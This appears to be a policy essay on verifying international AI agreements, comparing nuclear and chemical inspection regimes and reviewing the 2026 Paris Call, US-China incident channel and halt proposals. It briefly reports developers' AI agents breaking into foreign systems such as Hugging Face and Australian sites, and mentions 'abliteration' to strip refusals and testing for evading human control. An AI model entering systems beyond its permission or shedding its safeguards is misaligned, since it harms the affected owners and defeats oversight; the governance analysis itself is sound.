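Premise 1 is largely true, with one important exception. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were regularly checking its declared material. States responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider access in the countries that accept it. An AI agency that visited only registered data centres could similarly miss work done in unregistered ones.

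The International Atomic Energy Agency can set precise targets because of premise 2. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount with which a state might be able to make a bomb, and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month.

Premise 3 weakens the analogy because it describes training fairly well but the trained model much less well. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. That fits on a drive the size of a phone and can be sent over a 10-gigabit-per-second internet connection in under 15 minutes. An inventory check can reveal stolen plutonium because some is missing, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Running the copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

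Algorithmic progress would also make a fixed computing threshold ineffective, though more slowly. The amount of plutonium needed for a weapon has barely changed in decades, but Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given AI capability was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 29,000 chips for 100 days now would take about 3,600 in two years, and they would draw only 5 megawatts, making them much easier to conceal. Negotiators could agree on a threshold that falls over time, but it would cover more and more university laboratories and ordinary companies, and the agency would need many more inspectors.

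An international agreement could subject American frontier developers to inspection even though they are private companies and treaties bind states. The IAEA already inspects privately owned reactors in countries such as Japan. A government that joins an agreement passes a law requiring its companies to let inspectors in. The difficulty is political, because the US government would have to impose on some of its most valuable companies a duty that none of its own regulators can yet enforce.

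Trade secrets are a more serious problem. In nuclear inspections, the Additional Protocol lets states shield commercially sensitive equipment during a visit, and an inspector can count containers of uranium without learning how a centrifuge works. An AI inspector may need to see the training code or the weights, which are themselves the trade secrets, and anyone with access could copy them in minutes. Sealed computers that return only the answers to agreed questions may eventually solve this.

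The analogy is also flawed because an AI agency would have to inspect the two leading powers first. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the states without nuclear weapons accept inspection of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only where they choose. The Soviet and American inspectors at the missile factories are therefore a better precedent than the IAEA.

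So the conclusion holds for detecting large training runs while they still need large data centres, but not for controlling models that already exist.

### An expert body with no authority over developers

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows that expertise and near-universal membership are not enough. It has 193 member states and inspectors who visit private chemical plants. In 2023 it confirmed that its members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared.

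*The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) summarises a March 2026 report by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) on how AI affects its work. AI tools help researchers work out more quickly, and with less expertise, how to make chemicals, and could do the same for someone designing a weapon. The OPCW wants to work with AI companies, but it cannot make them submit their test results or consult its inspectors before releasing a model.

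Developers are hiring their own weapons experts. Anthropic advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives, who would design tests of what Claude can do in those fields and respond when suspicious queries increase. Sofi compares the job to a treaty inspector's, except that the holder answers to a company's management and has no duty to report findings to any international body. Developers' published tests focus more on pandemics than on chemical attacks, which are easier to carry out.

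The obstacle is jurisdiction, but the Chemical Weapons Convention already obliges each member state to forbid people and companies on its territory from helping anyone make chemical weapons. A government could decide that this requires it to check what its companies' models will explain about making them, and could pass the results to the OPCW. Sofi wants states to go further and make developers submit their tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to an outside body with the relevant expertise. This would cover only part of the danger from AI, but the experts, the forum and the basic prohibition for that part already exist.

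### What states have agreed

None of the new international arrangements on frontier AI binds the United States or China to anything that inspectors can check.

| Process | What it provides | Legal force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Annual scientific report; discussions among governments | The resolution creates the bodies but no duties for developers | None |
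| Paris Call (9 November 2026) | Common evaluations, shutdown mechanisms, incident reporting | Political declaration | Some published test results |
| US-China incident channel (September 2026) | Warnings of serious AI incidents | Political commitment | None announced |
| Shenzhen meeting (19 November 2026) | Human involvement in major military decisions, by the American account | Oral account | None announced |
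| China's proposed world AI organisation | Cooperation, access and coordination of rules | Would depend on its founding agreement | Inspection not a stated aim |

#### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and are to publish a yearly summary of existing research that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe any. Governments and others are to discuss the summary at the dialogue's meetings, scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. When the assembly appointed the panel in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries that voted against it.

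A scientific panel can help with a later treaty by giving governments a shared account of the risks. But it has no right to enter a data centre or demand a document, so what it knows about internal models will depend on what developers publish.

#### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Emmanuel Macron, the French president, held a meeting of leaders and companies that ended with the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The full text is in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and Britain signed it, as did nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The US Treasury secretary took part, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, and neither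 did Google, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

The strongest commitment is that developers will be able to halt any model they control, including models still in training or used only by their own staff, which most existing rules barely cover. An outsider could easily check this by picking a date, asking the developer to stop a run and timing it, although the text doesn't provide for such a test. The test also wouldn't show whether the developer would have noticed that something was wrong, and failing to notice was OpenAI's main problem in July.

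The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository. Anyone can check whether they publish findings, but the developer decides what is sensitive. Other commitments are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could do without changing its practices. On incident reporting, the parties recognise the value of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

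*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thinks the call lacks enforcement power. The criticism is fair. Libnanews (2026) notes that the French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions, and that Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. But the text remains open to new signatories, and Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to make AI a top priority of his country's 2027 presidency of the G20, which includes the United States and China.

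#### The United States and China

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the Chinese side announced a dialogue on AI, but Washington issued no parallel statement, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. At the White House in September, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", according to the American fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.

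The fact sheet gave no starting date for the channel and did not describe the incidents that would justify a call or indicate what each side would tell the other (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the channel was not yet operating and that officials still relied mostly on direct contact between senior figures.

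In a speech ahead of the November meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods of testing advanced models before release. The speech is quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told the American broadcaster CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne quotes him describing the agreement's scope in two ways, first as "any military decisions" and then as "major military actions". *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, cites the official news agency as reporting that Xi said the countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under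 human control. That is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it. The White House had published no summary by 20 November, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

In November 2024, by contrast, both governments published summaries saying that Joe Biden and Xi had agreed on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement would be broader, but the only public evidence for it is one minister's television interview. Whatever its terms, it would also be hard to verify, because a foreign government cannot see who approved a strike, and an officer who approves one two seconds after a computer recommends it is still "involved" in some sense.

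The incident channel is more promising in practice, even without verification. If the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had attacked a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have suspected the American government, because for about a week nobody knew whose agents they were. With a working channel, Beijing could have asked. Washington could not have answered correctly until OpenAI worked out what had happened on 20 July, but it could have said that it had ordered no attack and was asking the developers. That might have been enough to prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

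A hotline between governments might go unanswered in a crisis. ChinaTalk's *how trump and xi can do ai safety*, by a former American diplomat, describes how China suspended several military and law enforcement dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Technical staff who exchange routine messages every week might be more likely to keep talking in a crisis than ministers using a special line for the first time.

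Carnegie Endowment (2026) proposes limited sharing of information about emerging threats and of methods for testing for dangerous capabilities, such as evading human control. These exchanges need little verification because each side can see what it receives. Sharing tests carries some risk, however, because a detailed test for a dangerous capability can also help someone train a model to have it.

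#### China's proposed organisation

Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China has presented it as a way to coordinate rules and share the benefits of AI with developing countries, which makes it closer to a development body than an inspectorate. It could help set common standards, but governments worried about Chinese or American models would still need someone else to check those models.

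### Are treaties too slow?

Just Security's article on AI governance raises the objection that technology may make a treaty outdated before governments finish negotiating it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, 25 years after the first nuclear explosion, while frontier AI developers release new models every few months. A treaty written in 2023 around GPT-4's capabilities would be of little use now.

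The usual reply is that a treaty can set procedures and leave technical details to a body that can change them. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, lets its members tighten the limits on listed chemicals by a decision that binds all of them without a new ratification. An AI treaty could similarly create duties to register large computing clusters, report incidents and admit inspectors, and leave the thresholds to a technical committee.

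Delegation helps, but it is not always fast. Attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention used a simplified procedure to add that family of agents to its lists, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the attack. An AI committee would have to work much faster, so governments would have to accept its binding decisions without individually approving them. Governments with the most powerful AI developers would have the most to lose from this arrangement.

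Some agreements don't need frequent changes, and states can conclude them quickly. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, and the Soviet Union did not tell its neighbours until radiation had reached Sweden. Five months later governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which entered into force that October. Whatever the reactor design, it obliges a state to inform others without delay when an accident might spread radiation across a border in amounts that matter for safety.

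An equivalent for AI would require a state to notify any country whose systems a developer's agent had entered. It would have helped Australia only if American law also required OpenAI to tell the US government promptly. With both rules in place, the 30-day delay between OpenAI's discovery and its email to Australia would have been a clear violation. Compliance could be partly checked, because a victim that discovered an intrusion itself would know that it had not been notified.

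The UN Security Council offers an even faster route because it can impose duties on every member state at once. It did so in 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires states to pass laws that keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. The United States and China each have a veto, so this would work only for a duty both wanted. A plausible candidate is a duty to stop developers' AI agents from breaking into foreign systems.

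The objection about speed is therefore strong against a treaty that lists dangerous capabilities or permanently fixes a computing threshold, but weak against one that covers notification, logs and inspection.

### The case against a treaty

The most ambitious proposals would stop development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous advances in AI capabilities while preserving access to today's safe applications. The coalition would limit the scale of training, track chips to verify those limits, and restrict dangerous research.

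The case for such an agreement starts from the same competition that led Anthropic to drop its pledge to pause. Each developer and government has a reason not to stop alone, but if they all stopped together and each could confirm that the others had, none would fall behind.

Opponents can accept that reasoning and still object that the confirmation is not available. By the earlier formula, detection would have to be almost certain, because a secret violation might bring an enormous gain, and the methods that Shih and colleagues discuss are far from that reliable. The restriction on research makes the problem harder. It belongs in the plan because better algorithms would let a cheat get round the limits on computing power. But a few researchers with a modest number of chips can discover an algorithm, and no measurement would reveal their work the way power use can reveal large-scale computing.

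Verification might also work unequally. American journalists, courts and whistleblowers expose a good deal about American companies. Reuters first reported on the German wiki site, and a state prosecutor obtained OpenAI's figure of more than 80 incidents. China has fewer such checks, so the United States might comply more fully because its violations would be easier to find. Chinese officials could reply that the American government has access to most of the world's leading developers and far more advanced chips, and that inspections would mainly help it preserve that lead.

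The current US government does not want to slow down. After the September summit, Trump said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Bessent argues that an American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before Shenzhen, Washington tightened its restrictions on Chinese access to chips, and the Chinese government objected. Chip controls and chip verification both rely on knowing where chips are, so if China comes to see tracking as a way to deny it computing power, it will be less willing to accept tracking as a way to verify compliance with an agreement.

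A ban would have drawbacks even if everyone complied with it. It might delay medicines and better cyber defence, and whoever controlled an agency able to monitor most of the world's computing power could misuse it.

Together, these objections show that a comprehensive halt would not work with present technology unless governments become frightened enough to accept very intrusive inspections. The objections are much weaker against an agreement on notification or on isolating dangerous tests. A country gains almost nothing by letting its developers run hacking agents on the open internet, so it has little reason to cheat. Smaller agreements would also let the two sides test their verification methods before anything important depended on them.

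### Countries that build no frontier systems

Most governments have no developer to protect and no frontier data centres to inspect, so an agreement would demand little of them. They have a strong interest in one because systems that they can neither inspect nor switch off may harm their citizens. The channel between the United States and China does not help them. For example, neither country has promised to notify the Australian government if an American AI agent breaks into another Australian site.

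These countries might want an AI treaty to give them warning of incidents, a vote on the rules, and access to the technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered a similar bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate towards disarmament. Many feel that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. With AI, these countries would be wise to ask for rights that take effect immediately, such as notice of incidents, before accepting limits on their own future developers.

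Developers in poorer countries benefit from models whose weights are public, but nobody can recall such a model if it proves dangerous. The Paris signatories faced this conflict when they considered "abliteration", altering a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. They acknowledged both the risk and the value of open models but did not resolve the conflict.

Some countries without frontier developers have considerable leverage. The Netherlands has ASML, and Japan and South Korea make essential chip materials and memory. In November, nine countries, including Australia, India and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration with the United States to protect AI supply chains, VOA reports. The declaration covers theft, smuggling and attacks on infrastructure. China objected to closed and exclusive groupings. The partners could have asked for notice of AI incidents in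 return for their help with supply chains, and still could.

Australia could partly protect itself without waiting for new international agreements. Its parliament could require every developer that does business in the country, as OpenAI does, to report any access by its agents to Australian systems within days of discovering it. The government could fine companies that failed to comply, or restrict their sales. The law would be hard to enforce against a developer that sold nothing in Australia, so Australia would still need the cooperation of the country where that developer was based.
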